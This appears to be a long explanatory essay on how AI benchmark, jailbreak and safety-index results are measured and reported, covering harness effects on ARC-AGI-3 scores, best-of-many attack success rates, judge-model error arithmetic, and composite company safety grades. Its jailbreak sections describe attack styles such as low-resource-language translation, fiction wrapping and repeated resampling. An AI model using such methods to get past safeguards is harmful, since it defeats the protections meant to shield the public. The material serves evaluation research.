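Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a consultancy's account that draws on Epoch's newsletter and a secondary leaderboard, reports that scores rose after the correction while the ranking of models stayed much the same. One would expect this if the old answer key had rejected correct answers from every model. The account puts GPT-5.5's Tier 4 score at about 35% before the correction and 72.5% after it, a rise probably too large for the correction alone to explain. On 48 private problems, 35% is about 17 correct answers, and on the 41 that remain, 72.5% is about 30. Epoch corrected only 12 Tier 4 problems, so even if the model got all 12 right under the new key, it would barely reach the new score. The two runs may have differed in their settings, or the model may have been lucky.

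Making tasks public did not bring a much quicker audit. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and published its audit 18 months later. Faster checking with AI models probably mattered more than openness to finding the errors. OpenAI and Epoch have both used models to look for faults that would have taken experts a very long time to find. The owner of a secret test can do the same without showing it to anyone, but the public still has to trust the owner to look and to publish what it finds.

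An owner who keeps tasks hidden can at least publish evidence that they are sound. ARC Prize, a foundation that makes puzzle tests for AI, reports top scores only on sets that it doesn't publish. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation recruited members of the public to attempt the tasks for its ARC-AGI-2 test, and kept only tasks that at least two people had solved. Readers therefore know that ordinary people can solve the hidden tasks, even without seeing them.

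Another approach is to use questions that nobody has answered yet. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* introduces 68 mathematical conjectures written in Lean, a programming language for proofs. A computer can check any proof a model submits, so there is no answer key to leak. Translating a conjecture into Lean can still introduce mistakes. Epoch had AI translate 18 of the 68 and warns that errors may remain. This approach only suits fields where a computer can verify an answer, which excludes most questions about safety.

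### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. In September 2026, on the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize published two scores for it, 62.7% and 99.9%. The tasks and the model were the same, but ARC Prize had changed the harness, the software around a model that supplies its tools, memory and instructions.

On ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes that it chooses to write. On the Provider Adapter harness, it also keeps its hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and condenses long conversations so that it can reuse earlier work. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts:

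| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The two famous scores come from different effort levels as well as different harnesses. At maximum effort, changing only the harness changes the score by 36 points. Effort makes a large difference on the Standard harness but hardly any on the Provider Adapter, so a reader who saw only one column of the table could not have predicted the other. Oddly, Astra scored twice as high on the Standard harness with no reasoning as with a little. This may be chance, since ARC Prize lists only one score for each setting.

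Both scores are legitimate. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies on equal terms, and the Provider Adapter to see what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. For a claim about danger, the higher score usually matters more, because people who want to misuse a model will choose the software that works best.

Comparing scores from different harnesses is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that many outlets, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with a score of 7.8% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The 7.8% came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a huge improvement. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, uses 99.9% as the headline figure. Rival models may benefit from better software too. TNW reports that Nvidia built a harness on which Claude Opus 5,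 which had scored 30.2%, cleared every level.

Outsiders also need to know exactly which model the developer tested. TNW reports that Fortune compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post and found that OpenAI had altered five figures after publication. One was GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a cyberattack benchmark, which rose from 5.5% to 11.5%. The higher figure came from a reasoning level that OpenAI does not sell, so no customer could reproduce it. Astra's own hallucination rate (how often the model makes things up) went from 4.2% to 2% and back again. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few points depending on the model version, the software and the run. That is fair, but it is also a reason to print the version and the software next to the score. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI, a data company, suggested that companies say what changed whenever they revise a published figure.

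Epoch's page for FrontierMath is a good example of disclosure for a secret test. It gives the full prompt, the versions of the software libraries, and the limits of 30 seconds per calculation and a million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Outsiders still can't rerun FrontierMath, but they can see what the model was allowed to do. When OpenAI reported much higher FrontierMath results for its o3-mini model than Epoch had obtained, Epoch could only guess at the reason. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* quotes Epoch as suggesting that OpenAI may have used better software, more computing time or a different selection of problems. Epoch added that it lacked "full insight into their methods".

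### How many attempts?

A model that fails a task once may succeed if someone asks again. If each attempt has probability *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is:

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

If an outcome has a 2% chance of occurring on each attempt, the chance that it occurs at least once in 50 independent attempts is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. A developer could truthfully report either 2% or 64% for the same model.

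Chouldechova and colleagues show how this distorts research on jailbreaks, which are prompts or tricks that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Researchers compare jailbreaks by their attack success rate, which is usually the share of harmful requests for which the attack worked under some counting rule, rather than the share of attacks that worked. The counting rules differ. An influential paper by Huang and colleagues reported a rate of 89% for its own method on a Llama 2 model and 31% for a rival. The researchers collected 392 responses to each request with their own method and judged the most promising one, but judged a single response per request for the rival. A request with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 98% chance of at least one success in 392 attempts.

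Such a comparison can make an elaborate attack look better than it is. Chouldechova and colleagues sent Chu and colleagues' 160 requests to a small Llama 2 model without any jailbreak, 50 times each, at a setting that makes answers highly random. At least one response counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 jailbreaks Chu and colleagues tried on this model reached 88%, with a somewhat different grader. Most of the others were below 60%, so repeating the plain request was more effective than most of the jailbreaks.

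The formula assumes that every request has the same chance of success, but real requests vary. Suppose a model complies on 2% of attempts, averaged over 100 requests. If every request has a 2% chance, 50 attempts at each will succeed at least once for about 64 of them. If two requests always work and the other 98 never do, 50 attempts at each will succeed for only two. Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar effect when they varied how randomly the Llama 2 models answered. The average success rate on a single attempt stayed at around 20% over most settings, but the success rate over 49 attempts rose with the randomness, because more requests had some small chance of working. An outsider therefore needs the results for each request as well as the average, so that she can work out the success rate for roughly as many attempts as she thinks a real attacker would make.

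The rules can also reverse a ranking. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared a method that repeatedly rewords a harmful request with one called DeepInception, which wraps it in layers of science fiction. On one small model, rewording led by 32 percentage points when it had up to 25 responses and DeepInception had one. When each had at most five, rewording trailed by 50 points. The rewording method also ran fewer separate searches in the second comparison, so the number of responses may not explain the whole change.

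A developer testing for dangerous abilities has the opposite temptation, since fewer attempts make its model look safer. Google DeepMind reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, and later got about 0.72 when it recalculated the score with several attempts. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, uses this case to argue that single attempts understate what models can do, because real users can try again and keep the best result. Anthropic once planned to give its models ten attempts at such tasks but then reported single attempts. It had reasoned that a model that succeeds one time in ten can probably be improved without much trouble.

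Allowing a model several attempts at a task is realistic only if the user can recognise a success. A programmer can usually tell when code runs, but someone following a recipe for a dangerous chemical may not know which of ten answers is right. No single number of attempts suits every test, so the developer has to state and justify the number it used. OpenAI did at least state the number for one of Astra's cybersecurity results, which the software developer Simon Willison quotes as 99.2% within four attempts.

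### With and without safeguards

A developer can test a model before or after adding safety measures, such as training it to refuse harmful requests or filtering its answers. A test before these measures shows what the model can do, while a test afterwards shows what it will do for someone who asks. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, argue that developers should publish both results.

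Suppose a developer reports only that its finished model gave no useful help with chemical weapons. The model may know nothing useful, and then the result should hold up even if someone steals the model or finds a jailbreak. Or it may know a great deal but refuse to share it, in which case the result depends entirely on the refusals. A company preparing its next model would also want to know which explanation is right, because a more capable model will demand more of the same safeguards.

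Bowen and colleagues illustrate this with four models from 2024. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated each model's knowledge from a multiple-choice chemistry test mild enough not to trigger refusals. They then rewrote the questions as requests that a would-be poisoner might make. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 scored 70% to 75% on the knowledge test. GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests, while o1 complied with fewer than 15%. Gemini 1.5 Pro also complied with fewer than 15%, but it had scored only 45% on the knowledge test. Although o1 and Gemini look alike on refusals, o1 could provide much more dangerous information if someone found a way around them.

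The multiple-choice test is a rough proxy, since a model may hold back in ways the test doesn't reveal. The thresholds Bowen and colleagues use to sort the models are arbitrary, as they acknowledge. Their argument doesn't depend on either. Developers' reporting varied widely at the time. OpenAI had published both kinds of result for o1. Anthropic had tested versions of Claude with few refusals, without defining "few", and gave no results for the finished models. Google had reported only on the finished Gemini 1.5, and DeepSeek had published no safety evaluation of R1.

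Developers may be reluctant to publish details of which weapons questions their models can answer. Bowen and colleagues suggest that these developers disclose, at a minimum, whether their unprotected models exceeded a threshold they set in advance. They would also give government institutes access to the unprotected models so that someone outside the company could check the developer's claim.

### When the grader is wrong

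SWE-bench tests grade code automatically, with the faults described above. Deciding whether a model has helped someone do harm is harder, and most researchers use software for this too. Some search the model's answers for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry", and some use a judge model, an AI model that grades another model's answers.

Nguyen and colleagues graded the same attacks in three ways. In one attack, they translated harmful requests into Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Zulu and Guarani, then translated the answers back. A keyword search that counted any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a success gave this attack a 96.0% success rate, the highest of the eight attacks they tried. A judge model that looked for specific and convincing help gave it 2.7%, the lowest of the eight. When they read the final answers from one of the models, they found that 31 of 50 only translated the request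 back into English, which the keyword search had wrongly counted as a success.

Other disagreements are harder to settle. A third grader, trained on human preferences, gave DeepInception a success rate of 0%, while the judge model gave it 37.3%. Their order reverses for the translation attack, so neither grader is stricter in general. The models in this study were small and the researchers had no human labels for the answers, so these results don't show how often the judge model was right. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares six common graders against two sets of human-labelled answers. Even there, the graders disagree partly because each has its own definition of a successful jailbreak.

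If somebody has measured a grader's errors, the effect on the score is simple to calculate. Let α be the true share of responses that are harmful. The grader's sensitivity is the share of harmful responses that it catches, and its specificity is the share of harmless ones that it correctly passes. On average, the reported rate will be:

$$\text{reported rate} = \text{sensitivity}\times\alpha + (1-\text{specificity})\times(1-\alpha)$$

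A judge that sounds accurate can still greatly overstate how often a model responds harmfully. If the judge has 90% sensitivity and 97% specificity, and the model responds harmfully 1% of the time, the judge correctly flags 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.9% of all responses and wrongly flags 0.03 × 0.99 = 2.97%. The reported rate is therefore about 3.9%, nearly four times the true rate, and about three-quarters of the flagged responses are harmless.

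The error also hides improvement. If the developer cuts the true rate from 1% to 0.1%, the reported rate falls only from 3.9% to 3.1%. For very unsafe models, the same judge understates the rate, giving 46.5% when the true rate is 50%, so models look more alike than they are.

A reader who knows the judge's error rates can reverse the calculation by subtracting the false-alarm rate and dividing by the sensitivity minus the false-alarm rate:

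$$\alpha = \frac{0.0387-0.03}{0.90-0.03} = 0.01$$

This works well only if somebody has measured the false-alarm rate precisely. If it were 2% instead of 3%, the same published 3.9% would imply a true rate of about 2.1%. If it were 3.9%, the true rate would be roughly zero. For a model that is rarely harmful, a one-point uncertainty in the judge's false-alarm rate can affect the estimate more than the developer's changes to the model.

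Repeated attempts make false alarms much more likely. Suppose a model never responds harmfully, but the judge wrongly flags 3% of its answers at random. Over 50 attempts, the judge will flag at least one answer to about 78% of the requests. Nguyen and colleagues asked a Llama 2 model to answer 50 harmful requests 100 times each without any jailbreak, and their judge model flagged at least one answer to half of the requests. This may show, as they conclude, that a single refusal can hide unsafe behaviour. But a judge that wrongly flagged 0.7% of answers at random would produce about the same result from a model that never complied.

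Chouldechova and colleagues show that a comparison between two models can be misleading even when the same judge marks both. In their example, each model responds harmfully half of the time and the judge is 80% accurate on both, but the reported rates are 46% and 60% because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each. They also cite a real case in which two graders often mistook one of Claude 2.1's ways of declining for compliance, but rarely made this mistake with other models. They therefore ask researchers to publish the judge's accuracy separately for each model and each kind of attack. The same arithmetic applies wherever an AI model does the rating, including when a company uses one to rate its own work.

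### What benchmarks and company reports leave out

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. In 166 of them, the main or only result is a pass-or-fail rate, which gives a rude joke the same weight as instructions for a weapon. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those justify the levels by citing earlier research, an industry standard or a usage policy. The other 22 rely on the developers' judgment or on labels from a language model, or give no reason.

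The benchmarks also concentrate on familiar dangers. Yu and colleagues classed 170 of them as tests of known risks with known triggers, such as a fixed list of jailbreak prompts. Another 33 test for new forms of a known risk, and only two test for risks that nobody has anticipated. This is partly unavoidable, since it is hard to write a repeatable test for an unanticipated risk. But only 72 of the 210 include a description of the risks they leave out, though a paragraph would be enough.

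Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real use. Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse 2.2% of requests about self-harm and 4.9% of hateful ones. Hateful requests were nearly three times as common in a collection of real conversations, so the expected exposure is about six times as high for them as for self-harm requests. This correction is sensible for everyday harms but a poor guide to rare catastrophic ones, where a single request can matter. Yu and colleagues print the inputs for four categories, so readers can recompute the results. Two of the four printed results do not follow from the formula.

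In 2025 OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all published results of dangerous-capability tests and concluded that their models fell short of some danger level. Stein-Perlman's main complaint is that they mostly did not explain why the results supported this conclusion. OpenAI's o3 equalled or beat experts on three of four biology tests and did well on the fourth, but OpenAI did not say how it concluded that the model was still below its threshold. Google DeepMind gave Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on six multiple-choice tests without a human comparison. Anthropic listed thresholds for many tests but mostly did not say what they meant or which ones its decision depended on.

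Stein-Perlman also argues that companies got less out of their models than a determined user would. Anthropic scored Claude Sonnet 3.6 at 0.21 on part of a machine-learning test where METR had got 0.51 from the same model. Anthropic said that the two scores were not directly comparable, but did not explain why. Other researchers repeated some of Meta's cyberattack tests with better methods, and on one group of tests the score rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman accepts that Meta's model was not dangerous, but objects that Meta ruled out danger based on a test that could not have detected it.

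Some readers of the post replied that very high thresholds are reasonable because the tests are such weak evidence of real-world usefulness. They may be right, but the companies would need to make that argument themselves, and it would weaken any reassurance they draw from a low score.

Later system cards only partly address these complaints. Stein-Perlman objected that Anthropic defended Claude Sonnet 4 by saying it was less capable than Claude Opus 4, which proves little when Opus 4 may itself be dangerous. Anthropic makes a better version of this argument in Claude Opus 5's system card, where it compares the model with Claude Fable 5, whose alignment risk it had already rated as very low. The complaint about missing methods still applied to at least one test in September 2026. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers quoted by TNW, found that the GPT-6 Astra system card did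 not even give the number of questions in OpenAI's internal hallucination benchmark.

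## Composite indices: how many indicators become one grade

Few people have time to read every company's system cards, frameworks and policies. A composite index summarizes them as a score or letter grade for each company. Three recent indices cover leading AI companies, and each measures something different. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores 13 companies on how much they disclose about their main models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rates what 12 companies promise in their safety frameworks. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades the safety practices of nine companies and is published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI.

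### From evidence to a total

The makers of an index choose the indicators, gather evidence on each one, and turn the evidence into marks on a common scale. They must also decide how to handle missing evidence and how much weight each mark gets in the total. Epoch AI calculates from the data how much each benchmark counts in its capabilities index, but people choose the weights in these three indices.

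The choice of indicators already involves judgment. One of the Future of Life Institute's indicators is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. A company that tests its models thoroughly but considers the ban a mistake does worse on this indicator. Another indicator is whether the company answered the institute's own survey.

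Weights can decide which company comes first. Suppose an index has two indicators, each marked out of 100:

| | Testing | Governance | Total with equal weights | Total if testing counts for 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 80 | 40 | 60 | 64 |
| Company B | 50 | 75 | 62.5 | 60 |

B leads when the weights are equal, but A leads once testing counts for more than about 54% of the total. Readers need to see the separate marks to try their own weights instead of accepting the index maker's.

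Missing evidence can have the same effect. Suppose another index has ten yes-or-no indicators. Company C has published enough for the scorers to decide all ten, and it passes six. Company D passes five and fails one, and nobody outside D knows whether it passes the other four. If "unknown" counts as zero, C scores higher, 60% to 50%. If the scorers leave the unknowns out, D scores higher, with five out of six, or 83%. D's true score could be anything from 50% to 90%.

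Counting unknowns as zero gives companies a reason to disclose more, but it treats a careful, secretive company like a careless one. Leaving unknowns out allows a company to raise its score by hiding its worst results. An index maker could instead report both scores, along with the share of indicators with evidence (60% for D).

Scoring missing evidence as zero is fair in a transparency index, which measures what companies disclose, but in a safety index missing evidence is at most a clue about how safe a company is.

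### A hundred points for disclosure

Wan and colleagues give a company one point for each of 100 items it discloses about its foundation models, the large general-purpose models that companies adapt for many products. Of these items, 34 cover what went into the model, such as data and computing power; 30 cover the model itself, including its risks; and 36 cover its use and the policies that apply to it.

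The average score in 2025 was 40.69. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's three editions, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14.

Results on individual indicators are more useful than the total score to anyone checking a developer's evaluations. Twelve of the 13 companies published capability evaluations, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts that an outsider would need to reproduce them. Only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI evaluated risks before release and reported the results at release. IBM's risk evaluation was the only reproducible one. Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published evidence of how well their safeguards work, but none made it reproducible. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers could not judge how much contamination had raised the scores.

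Giving every item one point still weights the topics, because a topic counts for more when the index makers divide it into more items. Data acquisition has 12 points and computing resources have nine, while risks and safeguards built into the model have five each. A company gets as much credit for disclosing the water used in training as for disclosing its evaluation of the model's risks.

Two members of the team scored each company on each indicator separately. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the other 138 by discussion, which is about 11 disputed points per company. If each dispute were settled by a coin toss, a company's score would typically vary by about 1.6 points. Google's lead of 41 to 39 over Amazon is therefore too small to mean much.

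Differences in how the team gathered evidence probably matter more. Seven companies wrote their own transparency reports, and the team compiled reports on the other six from public sources. The team also built an AI agent to search for the same information. On an average of 13 indicators per company, the agent found relevant material that the human searchers had missed, though it missed material they had found on eight. An indicator can therefore be marked "unknown" even when the relevant information is public.

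Every company could then respond to its draft score. The responses raised scores by 9.71 points on average, and AI21 Labs gained 19. Some of the increase came from new disclosures, which improved transparency, but Wan and colleagues acknowledge that scores depend considerably on how much effort a company puts into the process. Ten more companies, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, declined to take part or did not reply, and have no score.

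The indicator definitions and the companies' reports are public, so an outsider can rescore the disclosures as well as add up the points. Arithmetic alone resolves one inconsistency in the paper, which gives Anthropic's score as 43 in one place and 46 in another. Working backwards from the paper's averages for groups of companies shows that 46 is correct.

### Has transparency fallen?

The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40.69 in 2025. Wan and colleagues conclude that the earlier progress has reversed. But they also rewrote most of the index, keeping only nine indicators unchanged from 2024. Another 36 came from modifying, splitting or merging old ones, and 55 were new.

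The new version is deliberately stricter on some indicators. A company could previously get a point for clearly describing several capabilities, even ones as broad as "text generation". It now has to list the capabilities it specifically trained the model to have. An evaluation counts as reproducible only if the company releases the code and prompts. Other changes made points easier to get. A company that lacks some information, such as the energy use of a rented data centre, can now get the point by saying so and naming whoever has it.

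The group of companies also changed. Fourteen companies submitted reports in 2024 and seven in 2025, and the 2025 edition added Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. New entrants cannot explain the whole fall, since six companies that appeared in both editions lost an average of 15.5 points, with Meta losing 29 and Mistral 37. But the new indicators affected these companies' scores too.

The best evidence of a real decline is that some companies have stopped publishing information they used to disclose. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions involved in training its model, but in 2025 it did not. To separate such declines from the effect of the new indicators, someone could score the 2024 reports on the 2025 indicators, or compare the two years on the nine indicators that stayed the same. METR made the first kind of comparison possible by publishing old and new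 time horizons side by side.

### Rating promises

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, compared companies' safety frameworks with practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Some governments now refer to these frameworks in law. The comparison used 65 criteria in four groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. One criterion is whether the company states the maximum risk it is willing to accept.

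Each criterion gets a mark of 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100%. This captures more detail than awarding one point or none, but two scorers could reasonably disagree about whether a framework addresses a criterion "partially" (25%) or "moderately" (50%). A promise that the company "will" do something gets a higher mark than a statement that it "may consider" doing it.

Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. The scores are relative to an aspirational standard, so a score of 18% does not mean that a company does 18% of what is needed to be safe.

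Stelling and colleagues publish their weights, along with the marks and reasons for all 780 pairs of companies and criteria. The four groups of criteria have equal weight, and for all twelve companies, the average of the four group scores matches the published total to the nearest point.

The same calculation exposes an inconsistency elsewhere in the paper. Its "peer ceiling" is the score a company would get if it matched the best mark any company received on each criterion. This ceiling is 54% in the summary and 51% in the results section. The whole difference comes from risk analysis, where the ceiling is 39% in one table and 28% in another. The 39% figure seems more likely, because OpenAI itself scored 28% on risk analysis, and the ceiling could be that low only if no company beat OpenAI on any criterion in that group.

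Readers can also test how the weights affect the ranking. Anthropic leads OpenAI by one point overall because it scored 49% on governance, compared with OpenAI's 35%. If governance counted for 10% and the other groups for 30% each, OpenAI would lead by about 33% to 31%. G42, which came third, would drop to fifth, behind Meta and Google DeepMind. The paper discloses that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, so a reader might be particularly interested in that result.

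SaferAI's first rating, in 2024, covered all of a company's public documents, including its system cards and research papers. The new one covers only the frameworks. Stelling and colleagues give three reasons for the change. A framework is a continuing commitment, whereas a paper may describe something the company did once. Large companies publish more, so counting everything could favour them. System cards vary too much in detail, even within one company, to be scored consistently. These are good reasons, but the two ratings measure different things, so a company's score could have changed between them even if its practices hadn't.

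The frameworks also change. The Anthropic framework that scored 34% dates from May 2025, and Anthropic replaced it in February 2026. Stelling and colleagues found that companies had sometimes weakened their commitments without a clear justification. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, but the final version, published in August 2025, did not. Grok 4, which xAI had released the month before, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyberattack tests. There may be a good explanation, but outsiders can't easily tell a sensible revision from a retreat unless the company publishes a list of changes and the reasons for them. An index maker should therefore name and date the version it scored, and preferably keep a copy.

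### Letter grades from a panel

For its summer 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence on 37 indicators in six domains until 3 June. It gave the evidence to seven independent experts, who assigned each company a letter grade in the domains closest to their expertise. The institute converted the grades to numbers, with 4.3 for an A+, 4.0 for an A, 3.7 for an A-, and so on down to 0 for an F. It then averaged the experts' grades to get each company's score in each domain, and averaged the six domain scores to get the company's overall score.

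The table below gives the published results. The last two columns are the lowest and highest overall scores consistent with the company's six domain grades, if the institute rounds each domain score down to a letter:

| Company | Overall grade | Published score | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | 2.55 | 2.90 |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | 2.10 | 2.45 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | 1.95 | 2.27 |
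| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | 1.05 | 1.47 |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | 0.57 | 1.07 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | 0.68 | 1.12 |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.80 |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.75 |

Averaging Anthropic's six letter grades gives 2.55, so an outsider might think the published 2.66 was a mistake. The difference probably arises because the institute rounds scores down to letters, which makes the average of the letters the lowest possible score. It reports Anthropic's 2.66 as a C+ (2.3), for example, although 2.66 is closer to a B- (2.7). All nine published scores fall within the ranges that rounding down allows. Under the same rule, OpenAI's 2.28 should be a C, as in the results table, rather than a C+, as in the text.

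The overall scores are therefore consistent with the published rules, but outsiders can't recompute them exactly because the results table gives domain results only as letters. The letter grades also omit some of the institute's findings. For example, the institute reports that OpenAI leads in Risk Assessment, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have a C+ in that domain.

Nobody outside the institute can recompute the domain grades. The institute set no fixed weights for the indicators within a domain, so each reviewer decided which mattered most. It also keeps each reviewer's grades confidential. For example, one indicator in the Current Harms domain is a company's result on HELM Safety, which is itself an average. A reader can't tell whether that average had a large effect on the company's grade or none.

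Leaving the weights to experts has some advantages. An expert can recognise that a serious failure matters more than several minor successes, which is hard to write into a formula in advance. Confidentiality may also let reviewers be franker about companies they or their universities deal with. But the institute could publish the grades without names, or at least the number of reviewers and the spread of their grades in each domain. Readers would then know whether a C meant that reviewers generally agreed or that they were split between an A and an F.

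Small differences between companies' scores depend on details that the institute does not publish. Z.ai scores 0.01 higher than Alibaba Cloud, although Alibaba's letter grades average higher. If three reviewers graded a domain and one of them raised Alibaba's grade from a D to a D+, Alibaba's overall score would rise by about 0.017, which is more than the 0.01 gap.

The order of the top companies depends much less on the domain weights. In every domain, Anthropic's letter grade is at least as good as OpenAI's, OpenAI's is at least as good as Google DeepMind's, and Google DeepMind's is better than Meta's. Alibaba would catch up with fourth-placed Meta on the letter grades only if Current Harms counted for about 39% of the total instead of a sixth.

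Averaging lets a strong domain grade offset a weak one. Anthropic's overall C+ combines a B+ for sharing information with a D+ for Existential Safety, which covers its plans for controlling AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. Someone who thinks good disclosure cannot compensate for the lack of such a plan might prefer the lowest domain grade as the overall grade. Anthropic and OpenAI would then get a D+, Google DeepMind a D, and the other six companies an F.

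Comparisons between editions also need care. The institute kept 35 indicators from the previous edition, added two on safety incidents and military use, and added a member to the panel. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C, but its score was only 0.02 short of a C+. The new indicators or the new reviewer could easily have lowered the grade without any change at OpenAI.

The institute publishes the grading sheets it gave to the panel, so someone else could repeat the grading with different experts. There is already some evidence that the grades depend on who assigns them. In the Safety Frameworks domain, the institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence, but its own panel assigned the grades. The panel gave Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C-, while SaferAI had scored Meta one point higher than Google DeepMind. The companies had updated their frameworks between the two assessments, which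 may explain part of the difference.

The three indices differ in what an outsider can check:

| | Wan and colleagues | Stelling and colleagues | Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construct | Disclosure | Written commitments | Safety practices |
| Marks | 0 or 1 on 100 indicators | 0% to 100% on 65 criteria | Letter grades in six domains |
| Weights | One point each | Published | Each reviewer's choice within a domain, equal between domains |
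| Missing evidence | Usually zero | Zero | Each reviewer's judgment |
| Can outsiders recompute the total? | Yes | Yes | Only within a range |

### Do the grades reward safety or paperwork?

Critics can object that such indices reward companies for publishing documents rather than for being safe. This is a serious objection to the AI Safety Index. The Future of Life Institute, which publishes the index, acknowledges that poor practice is hard to distinguish from poor transparency because companies control what they disclose. The objection doesn't apply to a transparency index that people read only as a measure of transparency.

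In the grading sheets, the entries for DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral on tests of biological and chemical risks read "Not Mentioned", and all three companies got an F in Risk Assessment. They may have run no tests, or run some without publishing them. The reviewers also disagreed about missing evidence on whistleblowing. Some found too little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that there were no reports of retaliation against whistleblowers either. A domain grade that averages their views may combine two different rules for treating missing evidence.

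Stelling and colleagues concede that a company with good practices but a vague framework could score below one with worse practices but a clearer framework. They argue that their criteria cover things a company ought to put in writing, so that regulators and the public can hold the company to them. This argument is convincing for promises, because outsiders cannot enforce a promise they have never seen. It is less convincing for test results, since a company can have good reasons not to publish what weapons information its model can provide.

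Indices can also overrate companies that publish a lot. The Future of Life Institute has to assume that official reports are truthful. Stelling and colleagues give xAI credit for the commitments in its framework, even though xAI committed to share its evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without a model card. They suggest independent audits, because outsiders can't otherwise tell whether a company keeps its promises.

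Eight companies appear in both the transparency index and the AI Safety Index, and their rankings in the two have a correlation of about 0.8. But disclosure affects both rankings, so they would agree to some extent even if neither reflected safety. A better test of whether the grades reflect safety would compare them with evidence that companies don't control, such as harm caused by their products or results from outside testers. The AI Safety Index already counts some of this evidence toward its grades, so that evidence can't serve as an independent check on them.

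The transparency results don't support the related objection that the indices are unfair to open-weight developers, who publish their models for anyone to download and run. The five open-weight developers scored higher on average than the eight others, but their scores varied widely. IBM and AI21 Labs averaged about 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged about 30. Publishing the weights earns a developer only one point directly.

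The objection has more force against the AI Safety Index. One of its indicators is whether a company prevents customers from removing a model's safeguards through further training. A company can do this if it rents out access to its model, but it has little control over what people do with published weights. A low mark for publishing them is reasonable because the risk is real. But open weights also let outsiders rerun safety tests without needing the company's permission or worrying that it will withdraw the model. The Future of Life Institute's index has no separate indicator for this benefit.

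National differences raise a similar problem. The institute recognises that Chinese companies may make few voluntary safety commitments partly because they deal with their government in other ways. It therefore gave the reviewers summaries of Chinese rules and standards for each domain, and let them decide how much weight to give a draft regulation in China compared with a voluntary promise in the United States.

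## Figures a company defines and measures inside itself

The people who grade companies for an index depend on what the companies publish or tell them. For some quantities, such as how much of its research a company has handed over to AI, only the company has the data. It also chooses the definition, takes the measurement and decides whether to release the result. Anthropic did all of this for its R&D Automation Index, which it published on 17 September 2026. The 26% figure for work that Claude "leads" comes from that index.

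### What the index counts

The index uses Epoch AI's scale of automation, from AL0 to AL5. According to Mint, AI plays no part in a task at AL0. At AL3, where it "collaborates", it can do large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, where it "leads", it needs only a high-level prompt and supervision. At AL5, it would identify a problem, decide what to do, and develop, test and deploy a solution without a person.

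Epoch AI compiled its own list of more than sixty tasks involved in research at a frontier company and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far it thinks current AI automates the task. It describes the list as a first attempt. Anthropic instead examined work its staff and agents had already done, using its own models to rate that work from internal records, including Slack messages.

In August, 26% of the work was at AL4 and none was at AL5. More than 90% was at AL3 or AL4, so at least 64% was at AL3, one level below the headline figure, and less than 10% was below AL3.

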